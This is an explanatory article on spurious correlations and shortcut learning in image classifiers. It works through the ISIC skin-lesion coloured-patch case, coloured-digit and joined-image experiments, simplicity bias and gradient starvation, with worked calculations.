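# Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers and Right Answers for Wrong Reasons

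## What spurious features are and how reliance on them is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "benign mole". Developers collect pictures with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. Any property that correlates with the label can end up in that rule, including ones unrelated to what the label means. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells the standard example of a classifier for cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a classifier can do well by relying on the colour of the ground, but it then tends to call a cow on sand a camel.

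In this example, grass is a *spurious feature*, a property of the image that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about, so the correlation can fail in other settings. The animal's shape is a *core feature*, which is what the label is about and should keep predicting it in new settings. *Shortcut learning* occurs when a model comes to rely on a spurious feature because doing so lowers the training error. The coloured patches beside harmless moles in the ISIC collection of skin photographs are also a spurious feature, and relying on them could do more harm than relying on grass.

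A *Clever Hans predictor* is a model that gives right answers from irrelevant cues. The term comes from a horse called Hans, who drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got them right only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans was reacting to tiny unconscious cues, such as jerks of the head (Schmidjell, Range and colleagues, 2012, *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*).

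Other researchers study the same failure under other names. Work on *simplicity bias* starts from the tendency of neural networks to favour simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones that predict the label equally well, while work on *group robustness* starts from differences in accuracy between subpopulations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that these communities share a goal but cite mostly their own members. Searching for only one name will therefore miss much of the evidence.

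### Why a held-out test can miss the cue

Standard training minimises the model's average error over the training images. The technical name is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, and $\ell$ is a penalty that is large when the model's answer is far from the label. Every image counts equally, and two rules that give the same answers on these images get the same score, regardless of which features they use.

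Before training, developers usually set aside a random part of the images and later measure accuracy on that part. This can detect a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that identifies cows by the grass behind them, because a random split leaves about the same proportion of cows on grass in both sets.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but when position no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three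 give the right answer on every picture made this way, so telling them apart takes pictures with shuffled positions or sizes.

Test data from the same source as the training data is usually called *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), and systematically different test data is called *o.o.d.* (out of distribution). Before the final test, developers compare candidate models on another held-out part of the data, the validation set. Delzer and Bender note that this set often contains the same spurious correlation, so the comparison can favour the model that exploits it best.

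A simple model of the data in Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Let Samples Speak*, shows what is going on in a few symbols. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds. Each image consists of a core part equal to $y$, a spurious part equal to $Ba$, and noise. The attribute $a$ agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, which is above one half, and $B \geq 1$ sets how strong the cue is. Among images with label $k$, the core part averages $k$ and the spurious part averages

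$$(2\rho - 1)\,B\,k.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $B = 2$, the spurious part averages $1.8k$, so on average it separates the two classes more than the core part does, although it points to the wrong class in one image out of twenty. At $\rho = 0.5$ its average is zero and the cue carries no information about the label. A random split gives training and test images the same $\rho$, so exposing the reliance requires images with a different $\rho$, or evaluating the model separately on the images where the cue points to the wrong class.

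### What makes a feature spurious

Everyone agrees that the cow classifier is faulty, but there are roughly three competing answers to what makes grass a spurious feature.

The textbook definition of a spurious correlation is causal. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because another variable causes both of the correlated variables. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) adopts this definition, calling an attribute spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but has no causal relation to it. The definition is appealing because whether an attribute is spurious does not depend on who is asking. But on the popular view of causation that Bell and Wang set out, a link is causal if intervening on one variable changes the other, and a fixed set of photographs does not allow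 such an experiment. The direction of causation also matters for images. A tumour changes how the skin looks, but painting a healthy mole black does not cause cancer, so the definition has to count causal links that run from the label to the image. Otherwise, core features would be spurious too.

Another way to define spurious features is by their instability. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call such features spurious because their link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift. The same survey also gives the statistical definition, and its formal definition describes the attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, which is odd given how well it predicts the label in training. Stability has a major practical advantage, which is that researchers can test it by collecting images elsewhere. However, Bell and Wang observe that papers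 rarely specify the settings in which a link has to hold. The choice matters because images from another city may give a different result from images from another continent, and no correlation would hold in every conceivable dataset.

The remaining criterion is the intention of the people who build or use the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on out-of-distribution data, but they contrast it with an "intended solution" and concede that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang make intention the centre of their account. One of their examples is a photograph of an angler holding a tench, from the image collection ImageNet. The angler is irrelevant only because the list of labels includes "tench" but not "angler".

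Bell and Wang also give an example for which the three definitions give different results. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation between them is spurious under the causal definition. But the correlation is stable in nature, so it is not spurious under the stability definition. Under the intention definition, the answer depends on the purpose. Measuring brightness may be enough for someone who only wants to forecast tides, but not for someone who wants to know what moves the water.

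In practice researchers seldom use the textbook definition. Bell and Wang sorted 287 machine learning papers by the reasons they give for objecting to a correlation, allowing several reasons per paper:

| Reason for objecting | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
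| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

Sorting of this kind involves judgement, but the gap between the first and last rows is too wide for that to matter much. The rows on relevance, harm and human-likeness all concern what people intend the system to do. These intentions can also conflict. For example, a hospital may want a system that detects what its doctors miss, and requiring human-like reasoning would rule that out.

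A sticker beside a mole is spurious under any of these definitions, because it neither causes nor results from cancer, its use can vary from clinic to clinic, and no dermatologist wants a diagnosis based on it. The choice of definition matters more for features like an animal's surroundings, which carry some information about what the animal is.

The phrase "right for the right reasons" raises the same dispute. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. This definition combines a stability condition with an intention condition. Their motivating case comes from hospital records rather than images. A model for deciding which pneumonia patients should get priority learned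 that asthma lowers the risk of readmission. This was true in the records because asthmatic patients, whose real risk was higher, had received better care from the start. A held-out test on the same records would have confirmed the rule. If the hospital had acted on it, those patients could have lost the care that had kept their readmissions low.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue, researchers look at images where the cue does not match the label. They sort the images into *groups*, each containing all images that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A second two-valued cue makes it eight. A *minority group* has few training images, usually because the cue there points to the wrong label. One example is the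 landbirds on water in Waterbirds, a test set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test images and the model is right on a fraction $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ of that group, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g.$$

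Take an invented classifier with two labels. On 95% of the test images the cue agrees with the label, and the classifier gets 99% of them right. On the other 5% the cue misleads, and it gets 40% right. Its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9605,$$

or about 96%. Nothing in that figure hints at the 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Now compare a classifier that scores 95% on the large part and 90% on the small one. Most people would rather have this one, yet its average is only 94.75%, and a developer who goes by the average will discard it.

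Suppose the first classifier is used where the cue agrees with the label only half the time. If its accuracy on each part stays the same, its average accuracy drops to 69.5%. Worst-group accuracy is useful here because an average of the group accuracies cannot fall below the lowest one, however the groups' shares change. Sagawa and colleagues apply the same fact to error. Among all possible mixtures of the groups, expected loss is highest when one group has all the weight, so guarding against every mixture amounts to guarding against the worst group.

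The floor holds only if the images within each group look much as they did before and someone has defined the groups, which is impossible for a cue that nobody has noticed. The estimate can also be imprecise. In a test set of 1,000 images, the misleading 5% is 50 images, and an accuracy of 40% measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Measures from medicine, and ways of looking inside a prediction

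Medical studies usually report *sensitivity*, the share of malignant cases that the model classifies as malignant, and *specificity*, the share of benign cases that it classifies as benign. If a model treats some cue as a sign of "benign", its specificity rises on benign images with the cue, and its sensitivity falls on malignant images with the cue. A test set that has no malignant images with the cue will therefore reveal only the rise in specificity.

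Both figures depend on the score above which a case counts as malignant. The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not require such a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A model that relies on spurious features can still have a high AUC, because a cue that accompanies the label in the test set improves the ranking there.

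All these numbers measure how often a model is right. To find out what it relies on, researchers often start with a *saliency map*, which shows the estimated contribution of each image region to the prediction. One simple method, which Ross and colleagues use, is to compute the input gradient, which is how much the model's output would change for a tiny change in each pixel, and highlight the pixels where it is large. This is fast, but it describes the model's behaviour only for images very close to the original, and the gradients can be too small to be informative when the model is very confident. A saliency map also shows only location. If it highlights the mole, the model may be using the mole's border, its colour, or a hair that crosses it.

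A *counterfactual edit* tests one feature directly. The researcher adds or removes the feature, keeps the rest of the image, and sees whether the prediction changes. If pasting a sticker next to a malignant mole changes the prediction to "benign", the model is using the sticker, at least on that image. The edit has to be clean, because traces of editing may also affect the prediction. The researcher also has to suspect the feature beforehand. Delzer and Bender describe algorithms that relax this last requirement by searching for a minimal change to the image that flips the prediction. A person then compares the two versions and works out what changed.

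## Coloured patches in the ISIC skin lesion images

The stickers beside harmless moles appear in images from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). ISIC promotes digital skin imaging to reduce deaths from melanoma, a skin cancer that can look like an ordinary mole. The online reference work dermoscopedia describes the archive as the largest openly available collection of its kind. Most of the images are dermoscopic, meaning the photographer used a magnifying lens with its own light to show structures below the surface of the skin.

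Independent groups of doctors and researchers collected the ISIC images, so their look varies a lot with the source (Penzel and Denzler, 2025, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*). Thousands of the benign images contain a large, brightly coloured oval patch next to the mole. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found no patch in any of their malignant images. Their paper, *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, provides the main measurements of how the patches affect a classifier.

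### Where the patches come from

Papers disagree about what the patches are. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts, and *S²COPE* (2026), a paper on finding the visual concepts behind a model's predictions, calls them calibration patches. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists "band-aid" next to "colorful patch" among spurious concepts. The difference has some practical importance because a calibration chart could appear beside any lesion, including a malignant one, while a band-aid would suggest that someone had already treated or cut the skin.

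Penzel and Denzler trace the coloured patches in the ISIC images to the Study of Nevi in Children (nevi are moles). Scope, Dusza and colleagues (2011) describe how that study took its pictures in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Stability and Volatility of Melanocytic Nevi*. In 2004 the researchers photographed the backs of 443 eleven-year-olds in Framingham, Massachusetts, and took dermoscopic pictures of up to four moles per child. Three years later they photographed 366 of the same children again. To keep track of the chosen moles, they placed a colour-coded adhesive dot below each one. They also used the dots to check colour and scale in the overview photographs of the back.

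The patches are therefore stickers. "Calibration" describes one of their two uses, and "band-aid" is presumably a guess based on how they look. In the small pilot for this study, reported in *The Framingham School Nevus Study* (2004), Oliveria, Geller and colleagues had already put markers in the photographs to check size and colour.

Scope and colleagues do not mention ISIC, but the archive's contents support the connection. It lists a collection called "Moles in children" with 9,251 images, close to the 8,973 images with patches that Nauta and colleagues counted. The archive bases the benign label on clinical assessment, a lack of change in repeated photographs, or both, which fits a study that followed the same moles for years.

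No malignant image has a patch because the patched images come from a school health examination, and skin cancer is very rare at the children's age. The moles with patches are also an unusual sample of benign lesions. The researchers picked the largest mole on the upper back, the largest on the lower back, and one random mole from each area, without looking for moles that seemed dangerous. Another collection in the archive, "Moles and melanomas", consists of lesions with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, and doctors mostly biopsy moles that worry them. Its benign moles are probably harder to tell from melanoma than the schoolchildren's moles, even if the patches are ignored.

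### Class imbalance and what the patch is worth

Nauta and colleagues retrieved 21,804 images from the archive:

| | With patch | Without patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 | 19,298 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 | 2,506 |

About 46% of the benign images have a patch. The classes are also very unequal in size, which makes plain accuracy misleading even before the patches come into it. A program that answers "benign" every time would be right on

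$$\frac{19{,}298}{21{,}804} \approx 0.885$$

of the images, or about 89%, without looking at any of them. Its specificity would be 1 and its sensitivity 0. The classifier that Nauta and colleagues trained has a sensitivity of 0.902 and a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set. With the same mix of classes, its accuracy comes to

$$0.115 \times 0.902 + 0.885 \times 0.750 \approx 0.77.$$

So a program that misses every cancer is 12 percentage points more accurate than one that finds nine cancers in ten. This is why missed cancers and false alarms need separate error rates here.

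The table also shows that every image with a patch is benign, but an image without one is still more likely to be benign than malignant. About 20% of the images without patches are malignant, compared with 11% overall. A program that called every image with a patch benign and every other image malignant would be right only 53% of the time. To do well, a classifier must therefore learn something about the lesions too, but it can also use the patches, because treating a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign never leads to an error in training. A classifier with a reasonable overall score may therefore be relying on both.

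The empty cell is the dangerous one, and it stays empty in any random test split, so someone has to make those images.

### The classifier and the two edits

Nauta and colleagues chose VGG16, a widely used network introduced in 2014. Its convolutional layers extract visual features such as edges, colours and textures, and its three final layers combine them into a probability that the lesion is malignant. The team took a version already trained on general images, froze the convolutional layers, and trained only the final layers on 80% of the ISIC images. Training could therefore change how much weight the network gave to its existing features, but could not produce new ones for skin. They kept the other 20% for testing.

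An image counts as malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy is at least 0.4. The team chose this threshold after looking at the distribution of predicted probabilities, and kept it fairly low to catch more cancers. All the sensitivities and specificities below depend on this threshold.

Without changing the trained classifier, the team made two counterfactual edits to the test images, removing patches from benign images and adding them to malignant ones. They removed the patches by *inpainting*, in which a second network fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. This network had first learned to complete pictures of celebrity faces. The team then trained it further on ISIC images without patches, cutting random elliptical holes near the edges so that it would learn to fill them with skin.

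The team located the patches using outlines that Laura Rieger and colleagues had published with an earlier study. Some outlines missed part of the patch. A leftover rim of colour could have led the inpainting network to restore the patch instead of replacing it, so they widened the outlines before filling them.

Earlier researchers covered each patch with a black or grey box, which is simpler than painting skin over it. But the classifier's training images contain no such boxes, so the box itself may change the prediction. Painted skin is closer to what appears in those images.

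For the opposite edit, the team cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into the 492 malignant test images. They discarded the images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361. They report that using all 492 made no significant difference.

### Splitting the gap in specificity

On benign images, the classifier's specificity varies enormously with the patch:

| Benign test images | Specificity |
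|---|---|
| All | 0.750 |
| With patch | 0.999 |
| With the patch painted out | 0.788 |
| Without patch | 0.537 |

The overall figure is simply a weighted average of the two original groups. Using the shares from the full dataset,

$$0.465 \times 0.999 + 0.535 \times 0.537 \approx 0.752,$$

which agrees with the reported 0.750 apart from rounding and small differences in the test split. Neither group has a specificity anywhere near 0.750. The classifier makes almost no mistakes on the moles with stickers, and it flags nearly half of the other harmless moles as cancer. A clinic whose patients do not wear stickers should expect something like the lower figure, provided that its moles resemble the ones in that group.

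The AUC has the same weakness. Nauta and colleagues report 0.89 for the whole test set. Suppose the classifier ranks every image with a patch below every malignant image, which is nearly true because it gives the patch images probabilities very close to zero. Then the AUC on the remaining images is only

$$\frac{0.89 - 0.465}{0.535} \approx 0.79.$$

It would be tempting to blame the patch for the whole gap between 0.999 and 0.537. Painting it out shows that this is wrong. The moles are the same before and after the edit, so the change from 0.999 to 0.788 measures the effect of the patch, and the rest of the gap must have another source:

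$$\underbrace{0.999 - 0.537}_{0.462} = \underbrace{(0.999 - 0.788)}_{0.211,\ \text{patch}} + \underbrace{(0.788 - 0.537)}_{0.251,\ \text{other differences}}$$

Removing the patch leaves more than half of the gap. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to occur in easier images, which are more clearly benign. The way the children's study selected its moles makes this likely. But other spurious features may also make these images easier. Scope and colleagues describe using a single camera and lens for the dermoscopic pictures, and all their subjects were children. The classifier may respond to the look of young skin or of pictures taken with that equipment, both of which remain after the patch is removed.

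The same moles may also appear in both the training and test images. The children's study photographed several moles per child and returned to the same moles years later. Nauta and colleagues describe a random split and do not mention keeping each child's pictures together. If they did not, the classifier was tested on some moles it had already seen in training, which would make the group with patches look easier than it is. The remaining 0.251 may therefore include this effect, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from the moles themselves.

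The split matters for any claim about the patches that rests on comparing images with and without them, because such a comparison would more than double the apparent effect on specificity, from 0.211 to 0.462. A classifier that ignored the patches could still do much better on the children's moles than on the others, so a remaining gap between the groups would not prove that a repair had failed. Removing all patch images from a test set also makes the test harder, which explains part of the resulting drop in specificity. In this study, specificity drops from 0.750 to 0.537, while sensitivity stays at 0.902 because no malignant image leaves the set.

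Even the 0.211 depends on the threshold, and perhaps on how hard the moles are to classify. Painting out the patch moved the prediction towards "malignant" in 99.7% of the images, by 0.268 on average. Most predictions had started so close to zero that they stayed below the threshold of 0.4, and only 21.1% crossed it. A lower threshold would have given a larger figure. Harder moles might have done so too, as Nauta and colleagues note, because the classifier would have had fewer other cues to use. The shift in nearly every prediction is therefore better evidence of reliance on the patch than the number of changed answers is.

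### How far to trust the painted images

Nauta and colleagues checked whether the painted skin itself affects the prediction. They painted over random ellipses in test images that never had a patch and compared the results with those for the original images.

In one comparison, the average structural similarity was 0.970, where 1 means two images are identical. This is weak support, because most of each image was untouched, which would keep the score high even if the painted part was poor. The classifier's output is more informative, and most predicted probabilities hardly changed. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559, so painting pushed the predictions slightly towards "benign". Many of the largest changes occurred where the paint covered part of the lesion, and a few where it covered ruler marks, which are another possible cue in these images.

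Paint on its own moved predictions towards "benign", but painting out a real patch moved them towards "malignant", so the paint is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.999 to 0.788 and may have hidden a little of it. If the paint had the same effect in both groups, the patch would account for about 0.23 instead of 0.21. Any traces of colour that the widened outlines missed would also make the measured effect too small.

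This argument has limits. The check used images without patches, which mostly come from sources other than the children's study, and the inpainting network may work better on one kind of skin than another. A small average effect also doesn't guarantee a clean edit in each picture, and Nauta and colleagues found several cases where the prediction changed a lot for no visible reason. The method supports the conclusion that roughly a fifth of the benign images with patches are classified correctly because of the patch, but it is less reliable for a single mole.

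Painting out a cue also works only if someone can outline it. The effect of the camera used in the children's study would be hard to paint out, so this method cannot divide the remaining 0.251 any further.

### Pasting patches next to malignant lesions

When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into the 361 malignant images, sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The 0.886 is slightly below the 0.902 for the full test set, apparently because it leaves out images the team discarded. The predicted probability of malignancy fell in 98.9% of the images, and the average drop in those images was 0.466.

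The paper's text says that 69.5% of the malignant images "that were initially correctly classified" became misclassified after pasting. This does not fit the other numbers. A sensitivity of 0.886 means that the classifier got 320 of the 361 images right before the edit, and 0.191 means that it got 69 right afterwards. The difference is 251 images, and

$$\frac{251}{361} \approx 69.5\%, \qquad \frac{251}{320} \approx 78.4\%.$$

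The 69.5% figure is a share of all edited images, not just the 320 that were classified correctly. If 69.5% of those 320 had flipped, about 98 would have remained correct, and sensitivity would have been 0.27 instead of 0.191. The paper's table also defines the figure as the share of images whose prediction crossed the threshold, without restricting it to correct ones. The patch concealed about 78% of the correctly recognised cancers, so the published sentence understates the result.

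To test whether the pasted patches had hidden something useful, the team painted skin over the same areas instead. The predictions stayed much closer to the originals, so the patches themselves caused most of the fall. The classifier may have learned that patches go with benign moles, or it may fail to recognise some lesions when any large coloured object is next to them. The team also retrained a classifier on images with the patches painted out. It still lost sensitivity when they pasted patches in, though less than half as much, which is some evidence for the second explanation. The fall of 0.695 should therefore not be attributed entirely to a learned association.

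The patch accounts for only 0.211 on benign images because it and the lesion usually both indicate a benign mole, so removing the patch often doesn't change the prediction. The patch causes many errors on melanoma images, where it conflicts with the lesion and the classifier usually follows the patch.

The figures also don't measure how often the conflict would arise in practice. The dots were part of one research project's protocol, and most clinics have no reason to use the same ones. The risk is greater where doctors mark suspicious moles with coloured stickers before they know the diagnosis. This is sensible, but it would put the cue next to the lesions most likely to be malignant.

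### Newer networks on the same patches

VGG16 was already an old network in 2021, and freezing its feature layers limited what it could learn about skin. More recent studies find the same reliance in other networks. Penzel and Denzler trained four of them, three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, which is a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. They used equal numbers of melanomas and benign moles, so the class imbalance was gone. For one version of each network, half of the benign training images had patches. For the other, none did. They then measured accuracy on test sets of both kinds:

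| Network | Trained with patches: test with patches | Trained with patches: test without | Trained without patches: test with patches | Trained without patches: test without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.1% | 82.8% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.4% | 85.1% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 92.2% | 83.9% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 87.4% | 83.5% | 84.4% | 86.3% |

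For each of the four networks, the version trained with patches performs better than the other version on test images with patches and worse on test images without them. A developer whose test images came from the same source as the training images would pick the version that relies on the patches every time.

Penzel and Denzler tested this reliance directly by gradually blending patches into melanoma images and recording the average change in the network's output per step. The change was at least eight times as large in the networks trained with patches as in their counterparts trained without. On average, the patch changed the prediction from "melanoma" to "benign" for all three convolutional networks trained with patches, but not for the transformer. Penzel and Denzler take this to indicate that convolutional networks learn the cue more strongly. The evidence is thin because the test used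 ten melanoma images, all of which the networks had classified correctly beforehand, with five patches each.

They also tested networks with general visual training but none on skin images. These reacted more to the patches than the networks trained on skin images without patches did, though the difference was negligible for ResNet18. This may help explain why the retrained VGG16 still reacted to pasted patches, since its frozen layers also came from general training.

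Two papers from 2026 extend the finding. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* treats the patches as a spurious correlation that EfficientNet-B4, a larger version of one of the networks above, learns from ISIC. *S²COPE* uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text. A trained generator proposes visual concepts, and a small classifier uses them to make the diagnosis. On a set of 29,967 ISIC images, the generator produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given information about the patches.

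The classifier built on these concepts still relied on the patches. Inserting one caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images that it had previously classified correctly. The rate fell to 59.9% after the developers filtered the training data and retrained the small classifier, leaving the vision-language model and the concepts unchanged. The comparable figure for VGG16 is 78%, not the published 69.5%, because this rate counts only images that were classified correctly beforehand. The 2026 system's initial 74.9% therefore looks slightly better than the older network's result, but the images and pasted patches differ too much between the studies for a gap of three or four points to mean anything.

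## Coloured digits and joined images: why networks learn the easier cue

The skin studies show that networks learn to use the patches, but they cannot show why, because images with patches also differ from those without them in other ways. To study why, researchers build datasets in which they control the cue. They choose how often it agrees with the label and how hard the core feature is to learn, then train a network and test whether it relies on the cue or the core feature.

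### Digits in misleading colours

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) gave each of the ten digits its own colour in the training images, then inverted the colours in the test images without changing the shapes. After standard training, a network classified 0.2% of the test images correctly, averaged over thirty runs. Random guessing would give 10%, so the colours were leading the network to wrong digits, and the shapes hardly mattered. A penalty on relying on single pixels raised the accuracy only to 31.0%.

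In that experiment, colour never conflicted with the label in the training images. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) used a version in which it sometimes does. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one part of the training data, 80% of the other, and only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. With the colour removed, test accuracy was 73.0%.

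The network may rely on colour because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, rather than because colour is easier to learn. If the two parts of the training data are equally large, colour matches the label in 85% of the training images and shape in 75%. Any method that maximises training accuracy should then rely on colour, however easy or hard it is to learn. To show that networks prefer *easy* cues, an experiment needs an easy cue that predicts the label no better than a hard one.

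### A digit joined to a car or a truck

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined two pictures into one. The upper half is an MNIST digit and the lower half is a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection of everyday objects. Images in one class always pair a zero with a car, and images in the other always pair a one with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class.

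After training, the team randomised one half of each image at a time by replacing it with the same half of a randomly drawn image, so that it carried no information about the label. Their AUC is the area under a precision-recall curve, not the ranking probability defined earlier, but chance is still about 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

| Network | Original images | Photograph randomised | Digit randomised |
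|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks used only the digit. They could learn the photographs, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when it had only those. The networks' confidence hardly changed when the photograph contradicted the digit, so a developer watching for unusually uncertain predictions would not notice the problem.

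The digit is still a slightly better predictor here, at about 100% against 95.4%, which could explain why networks use it. Shah and colleagues ruled out that explanation with artificial data that have 50 coordinates. A single cut along the first coordinate separates the classes for 90% of the points, but the other 10% carry no information there, so the best possible accuracy with it is 95%. Each of the other 49 coordinates separates the classes perfectly, but the classes alternate in seven stripes along it, so a rule needs six cuts. Networks trained on the striped coordinates alone reached about 100%. With the simple coordinate present, networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and randomising that coordinate reduced their accuracy to 50%. Trying 180 combinations of training settings for each size did not help. The networks relied on the worse predictor, which made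 them less accurate even on data from the same source.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. In its strongest form, simplicity bias means that a network relies on the feature with the fewest pieces and ignores the rest. The pieces are easy to count for stripes, but nobody knows how to count them for the border of a mole. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it is a hypothesis that spurious features in real photographs are simple in this sense. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) similarly complain that there is no general definition of a feature. They offer a definition and prove the bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

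### One training step worked by hand

Simplicity in this sense cannot be the whole story, because a cue can win even when both features need only one cut. The smallest example is a logistic regression on Li and colleagues' simple data model without the noise, with $B = 4$ and $\rho = 0.95$. The core feature $x_c = y$ is always right, and the spurious feature is $x_s = 4y$ in 95% of the images and $-4y$ in the other 5%. The model computes a score $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and answers with its sign. The *margin* $m$ is the score times $y$, so it is positive when the answer is right:

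$$m_{\text{maj}} = w_c + 4w_s, \qquad m_{\text{min}} = w_c - 4w_s.$$

The penalty for each image is the cross-entropy loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which most classifiers use. Under this loss, each image pulls the weights towards $y\,(x_c, x_s)$ with a strength of $1/(1+e^{m})$. All margins are zero at the start, so every image pulls with strength one half, and the average pulls on the two weights are

$$\text{core: } \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{spurious: } \tfrac12\,(0.95 \times 4 - 0.05 \times 4) = 1.8.$$

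A step of size $s$ therefore gives $w_c = 0.5s$ and $w_s = 1.8s$. The margins become

$$m_{\text{maj}} = 0.5s + 7.2s = 7.7s, \qquad m_{\text{min}} = 0.5s - 7.2s = -6.7s.$$

Whatever the step size, the model now classifies 95% of the images correctly and gets the entire minority group wrong, although the core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy. In general, the model misclassifies the minority after one step whenever $B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1$. For $B = 4$, this holds for any $\rho$ above about 53%, so the cue can be much less reliable than 95%.

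What happens next depends on the factor $1/(1+e^m)$. As the majority margin grows, those images pull less, while the misclassified minority images pull at nearly full strength. The cue's weight stops growing when one minority image pulls as hard as 19 majority images. With steps of size 0.1, training goes like this:

| After | Core weight | Cue weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
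| 1 step | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| 10 steps | 0.22 | 0.56 | 2.45 | −2.01 |
| about 240 steps | 1.83 | 0.46 | 3.65 | 0 |

Accuracy on the minority stays at 0% for about 240 steps and then jumps to 100%. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such data approaches the direction of the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every image a margin of at least 1. Here the two conditions are

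$$w_c + 4w_s \geq 1, \qquad w_c - 4w_s \geq 1.$$

Adding them gives $w_c \geq 1$, so the shortest solution is $w_c = 1$, $w_s = 0$, which ignores the cue completely. Training approaches this correct solution, so the failure in this example comes from the order and speed of learning.

### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Once the model can classify an image correctly from a feature it learned quickly, that image contributes little to learning other features.

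Pezeshki and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They give each feature a strength, which reflects how much of the network's initial response to the training data lies along it. They then ask how the network's final response $z_2$ to a weaker feature changes when the strength $s_1$ of a stronger one increases. Their answer is

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so making the strong feature stronger leaves the weak one less well learned. The proof assumes a network so wide that it behaves like a linear model, two classes, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and two features that overlap slightly in the training images.

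If this explanation is right, keeping the majority images from dropping out should help. Pezeshki and colleagues propose doing this with *spectral decoupling*, which penalises large output scores instead of large weights. In the worked regression, the penalty gives both groups the same ideal margin, which they can both reach only if $w_s = 0$. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy on the coloured digits from 23.7% to 68.4%, although the team used the test setting to tune it, as they did for the methods they compared it with.

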